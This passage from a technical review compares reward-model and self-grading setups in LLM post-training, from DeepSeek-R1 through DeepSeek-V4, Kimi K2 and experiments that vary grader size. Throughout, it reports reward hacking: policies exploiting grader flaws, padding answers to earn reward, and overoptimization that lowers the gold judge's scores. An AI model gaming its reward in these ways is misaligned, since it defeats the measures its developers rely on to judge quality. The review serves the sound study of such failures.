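| Total | 214 | 864 |

The reward model accounts for two-thirds of the arithmetic in training the small policy and one-sixth in training the large one. Training the small policy takes 2.5 times as much arithmetic as it would with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. But that is only a quarter of the total for the large policy, and a company that trains both already has the hardware. The amount of arithmetic also overstates how much the reward model slows training, because the policy has to write its response one token at a time, whereas the reward model can process the finished response in a single pass, which uses the chips far more efficiently.

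Memory requirements favor large reward models even more. A frozen network needs about 2 bytes per parameter, while a network in training needs roughly 16 because the optimizer stores extra copies and running averages. A frozen 72-billion-parameter reward model therefore takes 144 gigabytes, not much more than the 112 gigabytes needed to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Training a 72-billion-parameter policy takes about 1,150 gigabytes.

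These savings disappear if the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, because PPO trains the value model but not the reward model. Starling's documentation doesn't give the size of its value model. If it was a copy, the team had to train 41 billion parameters to improve a 7-billion-parameter policy.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Tülu 3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its successor. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, describes a mix of rule-based and model-based rewards for different types of problem. The reward model reportedly started from V3's own supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, which would make it the same size as the policy in both total and active parameters. The reward model would need about half as much arithmetic per token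 as Qwen's dense 72-billion-parameter model, but more than nine times the memory.

DeepSeek also had V3 judge answers, including its own, to open-ended questions by writing a verdict. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3's accuracy on RewardBench as 87.0% with one verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote over six. Voting helped most on reasoning, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%. A single verdict from V3 was less accurate than one score from NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on only 10,000 pairs of responses.

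Tülu 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, seems to be the exception among the year's releases because it reportedly used an 8-billion-parameter reward or value model with much larger policies. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, the ratio would be 0.11.

The implications depend on whether the small model was the reward model or the value model. A reward model's scores determine which responses the policy is trained to produce, so the policy can exploit errors in them. A poor value model makes training noisier, but the policy gains little by exploiting its errors. Tülu 3 became known for training on verifiable rewards. If the 8-billion-parameter network was the value model in that training, the reward still came from checking the answer. The pairing would then show that a small value model can be good enough for a large policy, which OpenAI never tested separately in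 InstructGPT, but it would not show whether a small reward model can be good enough.

| System | Policy parameters | Grader parameters | Size ratio | Grader's starting point | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct | 340 billion | 340 billion | 1 | Pretrained base | DPO, then RPO |
| HelpSteer2 experiments | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1 | Pretrained Llama 3 | DPO or PPO, among others |
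| Gemma | 2 and 7 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed | Unnamed reinforcement learning method |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Undisclosed | About 10 | Undisclosed | Similar method to Gemma 1.1 |
| Starling-LM-7B-beta | 7 billion | 34 billion | 4.9 | Yi-34B-Chat | PPO |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 and 72 billion | 72 billion (reported) | 10 and 1 | Fine-tuned model (reported) | GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion total, 37 billion active | The same (reported) | 1 | Its own fine-tuned checkpoint (reported) | GRPO |
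| Tülu 3 | 70 billion | 8 billion, reward or value model (reported) | 0.11 | Not established | PPO (reported) |

The developers say little about why they chose these sizes, and the reasons they do give all concern how accurately the model grades answers. NVIDIA credits its base model for part of the reward model's accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues point out that their 34-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on every test. DeepSeek let V3 judge answers because it did so about as well as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NVIDIA, Google and Nexusflow published no run that trained the same policy against a smaller reward model, so readers cannot tell from their reports how much the extra parameters improved the policy.

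## 2025–2026: language models that reason before they grade, and policies that grade themselves

The reward models of 2024 were large, but most still turned a response into a score in a single pass. Over the next two years, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, relied less and less on such models. Both companies reward mathematics and code with checks that don't use a learned grader. For writing, advice and other open-ended work, both moved to a language model that judges responses against a rubric of written criteria. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 use the policy itself as this judge.

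### DeepSeek-R1: no grader for mathematics, a full-size one for helpfulness

DeepSeek published two reasoning models in January 2025. It trained the first, R1-Zero, from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning alone. The main reward came from checking mathematics answers against known solutions and running tests on code. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that put their reasoning between the right tags. Training used 5.3 million responses (10,400 steps of 512 each), about 20 times as many as for InstructGPT. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

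*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for keeping learned reward models out of this training. Policies tend to exploit them in large-scale runs, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. An answer checker has no parameters, so this part of the training has no size ratio.

The second model, R1, also had to be helpful and safe, so DeepSeek trained two reward models. The helpfulness model has R1's architecture plus a head that outputs a score, so it is the same size as the policy, with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Its labels came from DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. V3 compared the two responses in each pair four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept the pair only if the average scores differed by more than 1. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length, so the model would not learn to reward length. It then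 trained the reward model for one pass over the resulting 66,000 pairs.

DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The model scores each response individually, including the policy's reasoning as well as the final answer, whereas the helpfulness model scores only the final answer. DeepSeek describes the safety model's training settings but not its size.

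The helpfulness model had more than 100 times as many total parameters as InstructGPT's reward model, and about six times as many active parameters. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. If each step still had 512 responses, those 400 steps covered about 205,000 responses, fewer than InstructGPT's 256,000. Rules scored some of the 205,000.

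DeepSeek started R1's policy from V3's base model and trained R1's reward model on V3's judgments. Any preference V3 acquired in pretraining could therefore affect both the responses and their scores. In its later models, DeepSeek removed the separate reward model.

### Turning a written verdict into a reward

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. DeepSeek-R1 used DeepSeek-V3's verdicts as labels to train an ordinary scalar reward model. A developer can also convert each verdict directly into a reward, and the method of conversion affects what the policy can learn.

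The simplest method is to count. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a 2025 paper on models that assist with research, uses this formula:

reward = (criteria satisfied) / (criteria in the rubric) − format penalty

A response that meets 7 of 10 criteria gets 0.7, but if it runs over 750 words, it loses a point and gets −0.3. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research answers, also gives each criterion a weight, so that an essential fact can count for more than a stylistic preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter grader that answers yes or no for each criterion. A program then combines the answers using each criterion's weight. The paper also tests a linear classifier that runs on a frozen judge model and estimates the probability that a response meets each criterion.

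Short rubrics produce many ties. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six possible scores, and if all the responses in a group get the same one, GRPO learns nothing from them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, reduce ties by dividing the criteria into hard rules, which a response either meets or breaks, and principles, which the grader scores from 0 to 100:

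reward = (hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second term is always below 1, so high scores on the principles can't make up for a broken rule. Suppose a rubric has three hard rules and two principles. A response that meets all three rules and scores 40 and 50 on the principles gets 3.45, while one that breaks one rule but scores 95 and 100 gets 2.97.

Some graders only compare responses. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, turns their judgments into rewards by having the grader compare every pair of responses in a group. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and a response's reward is its average result. In a group of eight, a response with five wins, one tie and one loss gets 5.5/7, or 0.79. This takes 28 comparisons, while scoring each response individually takes eight gradings.

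Win rates also don't show overall progress. Each comparison splits one point between two responses, so the group's average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the responses are. The average proxy reward therefore can't rise during training, which hides the usual sign of overoptimization. To see it, a developer would have to compare new responses with a fixed set of old ones.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4: the policy becomes the grader

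*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a policy the same size as R1. DeepSeek still uses rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. For general tasks, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. The paper's description of this training does not identify the reward model or give its size.

The learned grader's share of training seems to have grown. R1 used model-based preference rewards only near the end. For V3.2, DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent and preference training into one stage lasting thousands of steps, so that the policy would not forget one skill while learning another. If general prompts were present throughout, the policy trained against a learned grader for far longer than R1 did. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the change from scalar scores to rubrics made the longer training possible.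 It reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work well for mathematics. That makes sense if the penalty mainly protects against a flawed grader, since an answer checker has fewer flaws to exploit.

DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models in its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts policies, Pro with 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, and Flash with 284 billion total and 13 billion active. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy network also serves as the generative reward model and judges responses against a rubric. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the network both to write responses and to judge them. The ratio of reward model size to policy size is therefore 1 by both total and active parameters.

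DeepSeek first trained separate specialist versions of V4 for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and used reinforcement learning only on these. Presumably each specialist graded its own outputs, so V4 had several graders with the same architecture but different weights.

DeepSeek reports that this arrangement gives very robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the policy can apply its reasoning to judging. Its description of the grader includes no accuracy figure, no comparison with a scalar reward model, and no explanation of how DeepSeek rewards the grader's verdicts. The reward seems most likely to depend on agreement with the human annotations. If so, people still determine what counts as good judgment, but through far fewer examples than the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

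#### Distillation in place of the last reinforcement learning stage

V3.2 also had specialists, but they only generated training data, and the final model then went through the mixed reinforcement learning stage. V4 replaces that stage with on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own responses. At each token, a specialist acting as a teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student adjusts its own probabilities toward them. The student has more than ten teachers, and learns mathematics from the mathematics teacher and coding from the coding teacher.

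The student has no grader in this stage, but the teacher does a similar job. For one teacher π_T, the student π minimizes its KL divergence from the teacher. If π_ref is the student's starting point, simple algebra gives

−KL(π, π_T) = average of log(π_T / π_ref) − KL(π, π_ref)

where the average is over the student's own responses. The right side has the same form as the usual RLHF objective with β set to 1. The reward for a response is the logarithm of how much likelier the teacher is to write it than the student was at the start.

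Unlike a reward model's score, this objective reaches its maximum when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so more training moves the student toward the teacher but not past it. But if the teacher is a writing specialist that has learned to exploit its own rubric verdicts, the student will learn the same habits.

Distillation also lets a developer stop training at a different point for each domain. A mixed training stage has one stopping point, even if writing performance peaks long before mathematics. With separate specialists, the developer can use an early checkpoint as the writing teacher and a late one as the mathematics teacher. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a final stage with more than 40 teachers and notes that the best teacher for each domain may come from a different stage of development. The teachers may also differ in architecture from the student,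 so a small student could learn from much larger teachers, though DeepSeek doesn't give the teachers' sizes.

#### V4.1: models that write the tests

V4.1-Flash follows the V4 recipe without new algorithms, which suggests that the specialists still grade themselves on open-ended tasks. The post-training section doesn't name a grader, however. DeepSeek attributes almost all of the improvement from post-training to using more checkable tasks with greater variety.

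Language models now produce many of those tasks. For coding, one agent picks a starting point in a real project and decides what the tests should check, and another sets up the environment and test code. Several agents attempt the task, and an independent agent looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also trains the model to construct better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. A language model therefore chooses what the tests cover, even though no learned grader scores the policy's final program. If the policy misses a requirement that the test designer also missed, the tests won't catch the omission.

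### Kimi K2 and its critic

Moonshot AI adopted self-grading in July 2025, before DeepSeek-V4. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion total parameters that both writes responses as the "actor" and ranks them as the "critic". Kimi's announcement also describes the model as its own critic on tasks that a program can't verify, such as writing a research report.

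The procedure has three parts:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot trains K2 on public and in-house preference data, which gives it a basic ability to judge.
2. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to each general prompt and ranks them through pairwise comparisons against rubrics.
3. Meanwhile, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with K2's latest responses to verifiable problems, for which the correct verdict is known.

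K2 uses several sets of rubrics. Some state general values for the assistant, others are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot can make a criterion mandatory, but otherwise the critic may weigh the criteria according to its own preferences. This lets the critic handle cases nobody anticipated, but it also makes the rubrics a weaker constraint when the critic's preferences are wrong.

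Moonshot uses the third step to keep the critic and actor from drifting together. Mathematics problems give the critic outside evidence, because a response is right or wrong regardless of the critic's judgment. Moonshot expects better judgment on these problems to carry over to subjective tasks. This is plausible for faults that both kinds of task share, such as a gap in an argument, but less plausible for flattery or an irritating tone, on which mathematics problems provide no evidence. The report's account of the method includes no experiment that isolates the transfer.

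In addition to using self-critique, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the material K2 was given, and used its verdicts as a reward. This judge can flag an unsupported claim without determining whether the claim is true, so it needs less factual knowledge than a general reward model. Moonshot also added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The report's description of the judge does not include its size.

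Kimi (2026) announced K2's successor, K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters, and left the details of its training to a technical report. If K3 also grades itself, its grader is almost three times the size of K2's.

### What a policy gains and loses by grading itself

When a policy grades itself, the grader has the same size and starting point as the policy. This also meets Meta's condition that the reward model should have the policy's knowledge, and continues to meet it if the grader is updated along with the policy. A larger policy also has a larger grader. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as R1's helpfulness model and 1.3 times as many active ones. Larger reward models were harder to exploit in OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments, so the increase in size should make the grader harder to exploit.

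Grading with the policy's current weights also saves memory, though it still takes compute. It adds no parameters to the training setup, while a separate reward model as large as V4-Pro would add another 1.6 trillion.

The main disadvantage of self-grading is that the grader shares the policy's errors. Suppose a policy is wrong about 10% of the facts it states. An external grader that is wrong equally often, but independently of the policy, would miss about a tenth of these errors, leaving 1% of the stated facts as undetected errors. A grader with exactly the same beliefs would miss all of them, leaving 10%. Two models from different companies probably fall between these extremes, since they learn from much of the same public text.

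A self-grader often has information that the policy lacked while writing. It may have a reference answer, or a human-written rubric that includes a fact the policy doesn't know. It may also have more time to reason about a single claim. Part of this advantage disappears when the policy also writes the rubric.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) tests that case with a 4-billion-parameter policy that divides a task into subtasks. The experimenters varied which model wrote the rubric for each subtask and which model scored the work. The external model was a version of Kimi, which the paper describes as a frontier model.

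| Rubric writer | Scorer | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, one rubric for all subtasks | Policy | 67.77% |
| Policy, new rubric for each subtask | Policy | 72.26% |
| Kimi | Policy | 71.41% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10% |
| Policy, after training to write rubrics | Policy | 74.84% |

Replacing the policy with a frontier model in both roles added only 0.84 points, which is within the variation between runs. Writing a rubric for each subtask added 4.5 points, so in this experiment a specific rubric helped more than a stronger grader. But the policy learned to write better rubrics from verified outcomes, which open-ended tasks don't have. The result supports Moonshot's use of checkable problems to train a critic, but offers little evidence about what happens when a policy judges its own essays without such training.

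#### Frozen and moving graders

A developer can freeze the self-grader or let it change with the policy. The paper on AI co-scientists uses a frozen grader, copied before training from its main policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active. The size ratio stays at 1, but the policy moves away from the grader as it learns, as it would from any fixed reward model. The paper also reports that models small enough to run on the experimenters' own hardware were often too lenient when grading directly against rubrics. A lenient grader gives the policy little to learn from because it passes almost everything.

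K2 and V4 use graders that change during training, so OpenAI's scaling law, which assumes a fixed proxy reward, doesn't describe them. Updating the grader keeps it current with the policy's latest responses, which is the benefit Anthropic got by retraining its reward models every week. But Anthropic's weekly retraining also added thousands of new human judgments. A self-grader trained only on its own verdicts adapts to the new responses without any information about whether people like them. An update that makes some habit more common in the policy's responses may also make the grader score that habit higher.

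One safeguard is to combine self-critique with an outside reward. *AudioRSI* adds the win rate to a reward for the correct answer, with equal weights. If that reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets the same total as a correct one that loses every comparison. Qwen2.5-Math avoided this with a reward that was always higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Giving the win rate a smaller weight would do the same for *AudioRSI*.

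Another safeguard, which Google used for Gemma, is to check the policy with a model whose judgments the policy doesn't train on. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) rescored the policy's answers with two judges from different model families. The judges received a reference answer but not the rubric, and rated overall quality from 1 to 10. One was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which would make a weak grader for training a frontier policy, but independence may matter more than size when checking one.

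### Why parameter counts say less about a grader that reasons

The compute a generative grader uses depends on how many tokens it generates as well as on its active parameters. The estimates below are for grading a 1,000-token response, at 2 operations per active parameter per token. The verdict lengths are invented.

| Grader | Active parameters | Tokens written | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
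| R1's helpfulness model | 37 billion | 0 | 74 |
| V4-Flash, short verdict | 13 billion | 100 | 29 |
| V4-Flash, long reasoning | 13 billion | 5,000 | 156 |
| V4-Pro, short verdict | 49 billion | 100 | 108 |
| V4-Pro, long reasoning | 49 billion | 5,000 | 588 |
| V4.1-Flash, long reasoning | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 5,000 | 176 |

V4-Flash does more arithmetic than V4-Pro if it reasons at length and V4-Pro does not. V4.1-Flash uses half as many parameters per token to read a response as to write a verdict, so its active parameter count depends on which it is doing. Its total count is 552 billion for the main network alone, or 748 billion with a 196-billion-parameter memory module that the model uses sparsely.

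Longer reasoning improves some abilities more than others. V4.1-Flash has an effort setting from 1 to 100. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight demanding benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. The weights stayed the same, but the model produced roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Those benchmarks test problem-solving rather than grading, but a grader uses many of the same skills to check a proof.

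Extra reasoning helps much less with factual knowledge. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it can think for longer, but remains behind on knowledge because it has fewer parameters. On a set of short factual questions, the base version of Flash got 30.1% right and the base version of Pro 55.2%. A small grader that reasons at length may therefore check an argument well but miss an invented date, so parameter count still helps predict how well a grader catches factual errors.

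Tools are another substitute for size. Liu and Wang gave a 4-billion-parameter grader a Python interpreter so it could count words or search for forbidden terms instead of estimating by reading. On average, it agreed with preference labels more often than 8-billion-parameter graders that compared responses in pairs, and its clearest advantage was on instruction-following tasks. The two kinds of grader also differed in their rubrics and training data, so the interpreter may explain only part of the gap. Several developers and academic groups, including NVIDIA in its Nemotron-Cascade work, have separated the effect of size more cleanly by varying grader size within one pipeline.

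### What DeepSeek and Moonshot have disclosed

Scalar reward models remain in use elsewhere. Han and colleagues report that Meta trained its 2025 helpfulness grader on comparisons much like those used for the main Llama 3 reward model. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports show that each company has changed how it grades open-ended responses.

| System | Policy parameters, total and active | Grader for open-ended tasks | Grader's size | Grader's starting point |
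|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | 671 billion, 37 billion | Scalar reward model | Same as policy | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-R1, safety | 671 billion, 37 billion | Scalar reward model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion total | K2 as its own critic | Same as policy | K2, with judging added in fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion, 37 billion | Generative, with a rubric per prompt | Not stated | Not stated |
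| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | The policy itself | Same as policy | The policy's own weights |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion | The policy itself | Same as policy | The policy's own weights |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, 8 or 16 billion | Not named, recipe follows V4 | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that a report's description of its rewards doesn't give the information. V3.2's grader is most likely a DeepSeek model of similar size, since V3 had already judged its own answers to open-ended questions, but the V3.2 report doesn't confirm this.

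When a policy grades itself, its published size is also the grader's size. But the descriptions of K2's and V4's graders omit other things that affect their strength, including how many tokens they write before a verdict and how many verdicts they combine. Combining verdicts by voting was enough to improve V3's accuracy on RewardBench by nearly as much as NVIDIA gained by going from a 70-billion to a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

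## Experiments that change reward model size within one pipeline, 2024–2026

Three research teams each trained copies of a single policy against reward models of different sizes, a comparison that developers' reports usually lack. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, compared two reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, compared four. Raychev and colleagues compared ten generative judges, five that answer immediately and five that reason first.

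| Study | Grader parameters | Policy parameters | Size ratio | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 9 and 32 billion | 9 billion | 1 and 3.6 | Benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion | 7 billion | 1 to 10 | Benchmarks |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion | 4 billion | 0.15 to 3.5 | A 32-billion-parameter gold judge |

Hou and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues also did the reverse, holding the grader fixed and changing the policy.

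### Clear gains on reasoning, mixed results on chat

Hou and colleagues trained each reward model on pairs of chat responses, labeled with the one people preferred, and on answers to mathematics and coding problems, labeled as correct or incorrect. The policy and the 9-billion-parameter reward model both started from the same fine-tuned version of GLM4-9B. During training, the policy generated either 4 or 16 responses to each prompt.

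The table gives average scores on five benchmarks covering school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and general knowledge. The policy averaged 50.7 before training.

| Training method | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| PPO, 16 responses per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 4 responses per prompt | 52.0 | 53.6 |
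| GRPO, 16 responses per prompt | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better in all four comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 1.6 points, and the scores have no error bars. With PPO and 4 responses, most of the gain came from competition mathematics (51.4% to 53.5%) and graduate science (30.1% to 32.6%). General knowledge scores fell slightly below their starting level with either reward model.

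The table also suggests that a larger reward model is a more compute-efficient improvement than more sampling. Replacing the 9-billion-parameter reward model with the 32-billion one added 1.6 points, while going from 4 responses per prompt to 16 added 1.1. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Qwen2.5-Math, the first change raises the compute for a GRPO run by about 43% and the second raises it by 300%.

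On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language chat, the result was reversed, and the policy trained against the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues had removed AlignBench's mathematics and reasoning questions, leaving mostly a test of general preferences. They suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted the noise in people's choices more closely. Alternatively, the smaller reward model may have encouraged a style that AlignBench's grading favors. Hou and colleagues did not compare the length or style of the two policies' answers, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

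In this experiment, larger reward models helped most clearly on problems with checkable answers. They showed no benefit on open-ended work, which is mainly what developers now need a learned grader for.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters and used each in PPO. The larger one produced a better policy, but most of the improvement came from a jump on grade-school mathematics problems, and other scores stayed about the same.

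Larger reward models also help when they specialize in a domain where answers can be checked, such as code. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes code reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against them averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding benchmarks, a gain of about 1.4 points per doubling in size. Policies trained against a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged only 29.3, so training the reward model for code improved scores more than making it nearly five times as large.

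### Longer answers under the smallest reward model

NVIDIA's experiment covers the widest range of size ratios above 1. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 82,000 preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with size:

| Reward model parameters | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% |
| 32 billion | 93.6% |
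| 72 billion | 95.2% |

That is a little under 1 point per doubling. The starting checkpoint could matter more than size. A reward model built from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a newer model optimized for reasoning, scored 91.7% at best, slightly below one built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With Qwen3's thinking mode on, it scored 46.4%, worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training favored mathematics and code over general preferences.

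They then used each of the four Qwen2.5 reward models to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a 7-billion-parameter policy that NVIDIA had already trained on mathematics and code. The main measure was ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests on which a language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. Because such judges tend to rate long and heavily formatted answers higher, ArenaHard offers style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how an answer would have done without those advantages.

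With style control, the 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best result. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter one scored much better without style control than with it because, as its training curves showed, it was earning higher rewards by writing longer answers. Response length stayed much more stable under the 72-billion-parameter one, so the larger reward model reduced the same length bias that OpenAI had seen with InstructGPT's setup.

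Accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition was also about 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion one. On code, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%. The training prompts probably included no mathematics or programming contests, since NVIDIA's recipe left those out, so the mathematics gain would be a side effect. A policy that doesn't learn to pad its answers may reason more efficiently, but the study did not test this explanation.

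In further runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training tended to collapse early, so NVIDIA tried several stabilizers on top of a small KL penalty. One weighted every response equally instead of every token, which reduces the influence of long responses. Another kept rewards between −1 and 1 so that a single extreme score could not dominate. Each row below describes the best checkpoint before collapse.

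| Setup, 7-billion reward model | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| And equal weight per response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| And bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The last setup allowed the longest training and reached the highest ordinary ArenaHard score, but its style-controlled score and AIME accuracy were lower than the second setup's. The extra 400 steps seem to have improved the answers' style more than their content, though other settings also changed, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, a stabilizer that lets a policy train longer against a weak grader also gives the policy more time to exploit that grader.

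With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained stably and did slightly better without any of these measures. In the main comparison of reward model sizes, Wang and colleagues used one recipe, without the stabilizers, for all four reward models. That recipe suited the largest model, so some of the smallest model's disadvantage may have come from the settings. The comparison also used only one policy, with 7 billion parameters, and the benchmarks can't show where true quality peaked.

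NVIDIA chose the 72-billion-parameter reward model to train the models it released, Nemotron-Cascade-8B and Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking. It has 9 times as many parameters as the first and 5.1 times as many as the second. Each policy trained for about 800 steps. If each step used 128 prompts with 8 responses per prompt, as the settings suggest, each policy's training used roughly 800,000 responses, three times as many as InstructGPT's. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

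This stage raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's ArenaHard score from 70.0 to 90.1 but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 70.8% to 50.1%. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores to qualities people like, which can conflict with strict instructions such as a word limit. NVIDIA reversed the drop in the next stage by training with verifiable rewards, and the finished model scored 90.2% on IFEval. A reward model nine times the policy's size avoided the length problem, but it could not reward qualities that its training data had not trained it to score highly.

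### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gold judge, to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label other pairs of human-written stories and trained the smaller judges, also Qwen3 models, on those labels.

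The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and the policy trained on that choice with DPO. The current policy wrote new stories at every step, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the experimenters discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out.

They measured quality with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means that the gold judge should prefer one policy's story to the other's about 64% of the time. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answer without reasoning, the average rating of each run's five best checkpoints was:

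| Judge parameters | Size ratio | Elo, gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1 | 1467 |
| 8 billion | 2 | 1513 |
| 14 billion | 3.5 | 1630 |

Increasing the judge's size therefore continued to help after the judge was larger than the policy. The 163-point difference between the first and last rows corresponds to the gold judge preferring stories from the policy in the last row about 72% of the time.

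A formula fitted to all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type gives these gains:

| Judge type | Elo per doubling of the judge | Elo per doubling of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 136 | 176 |
| Reasoning | 116 | 119 |

The policy is the same in every run that varies the judge, so the gain in the judge column comes from training. A larger policy probably writes better stories before training begins, so the gain in the policy column includes that initial difference. A developer therefore can't conclude from 176 and 136 that RLHF itself works better on larger policies.

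The ratio of judge size to policy size was alone a poor guide to quality. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge (a ratio of 0.5) reached 1645, slightly more than the 1630 for the 4-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge (a ratio of 3.5).

The fit has six coefficients and covers few combinations, with one run each. Raychev and colleagues present it as a description of their data, not as a law for predicting new runs. The answer-only runs in the table above reached their highest ratings between steps 420 and 460, near the end of the roughly 460 steps recorded, so they may still have been improving. If so, the experiment shows how much quality rose within a fixed amount of training, but not how far a policy could be trained before its quality fell.

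#### What happens with longer training

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained for longer and did find the decline (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They built judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled the training data and served as the gold judge. The judges scored each response from 0 to 9, and three policies with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters trained against those scores for up to 1,200 steps.

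Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely overoptimized. Most reached the highest possible score from their own judge while their score from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold score generally peaked higher and declined later, but it still declined even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was 3.5 times the size of the smallest policy. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the decline either.

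This agrees with OpenAI's 2022 curves, in which a larger reward model moved the peak but did not remove it. It also suggests that Raychev and colleagues' large judges may have looked safer than they were because training stopped early. The two experiments use different tasks and training methods, so the number of steps before a decline in one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

#### The gold judge's own limits

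The gold judge in the creative writing study comes from the same model family as the small judges and policies, and the largest of the small judges has nearly half as many parameters as the gold judge. As with OpenAI's largest proxy in 2022, some of the apparent benefit of size may come from larger judges sharing the gold judge's mistakes.

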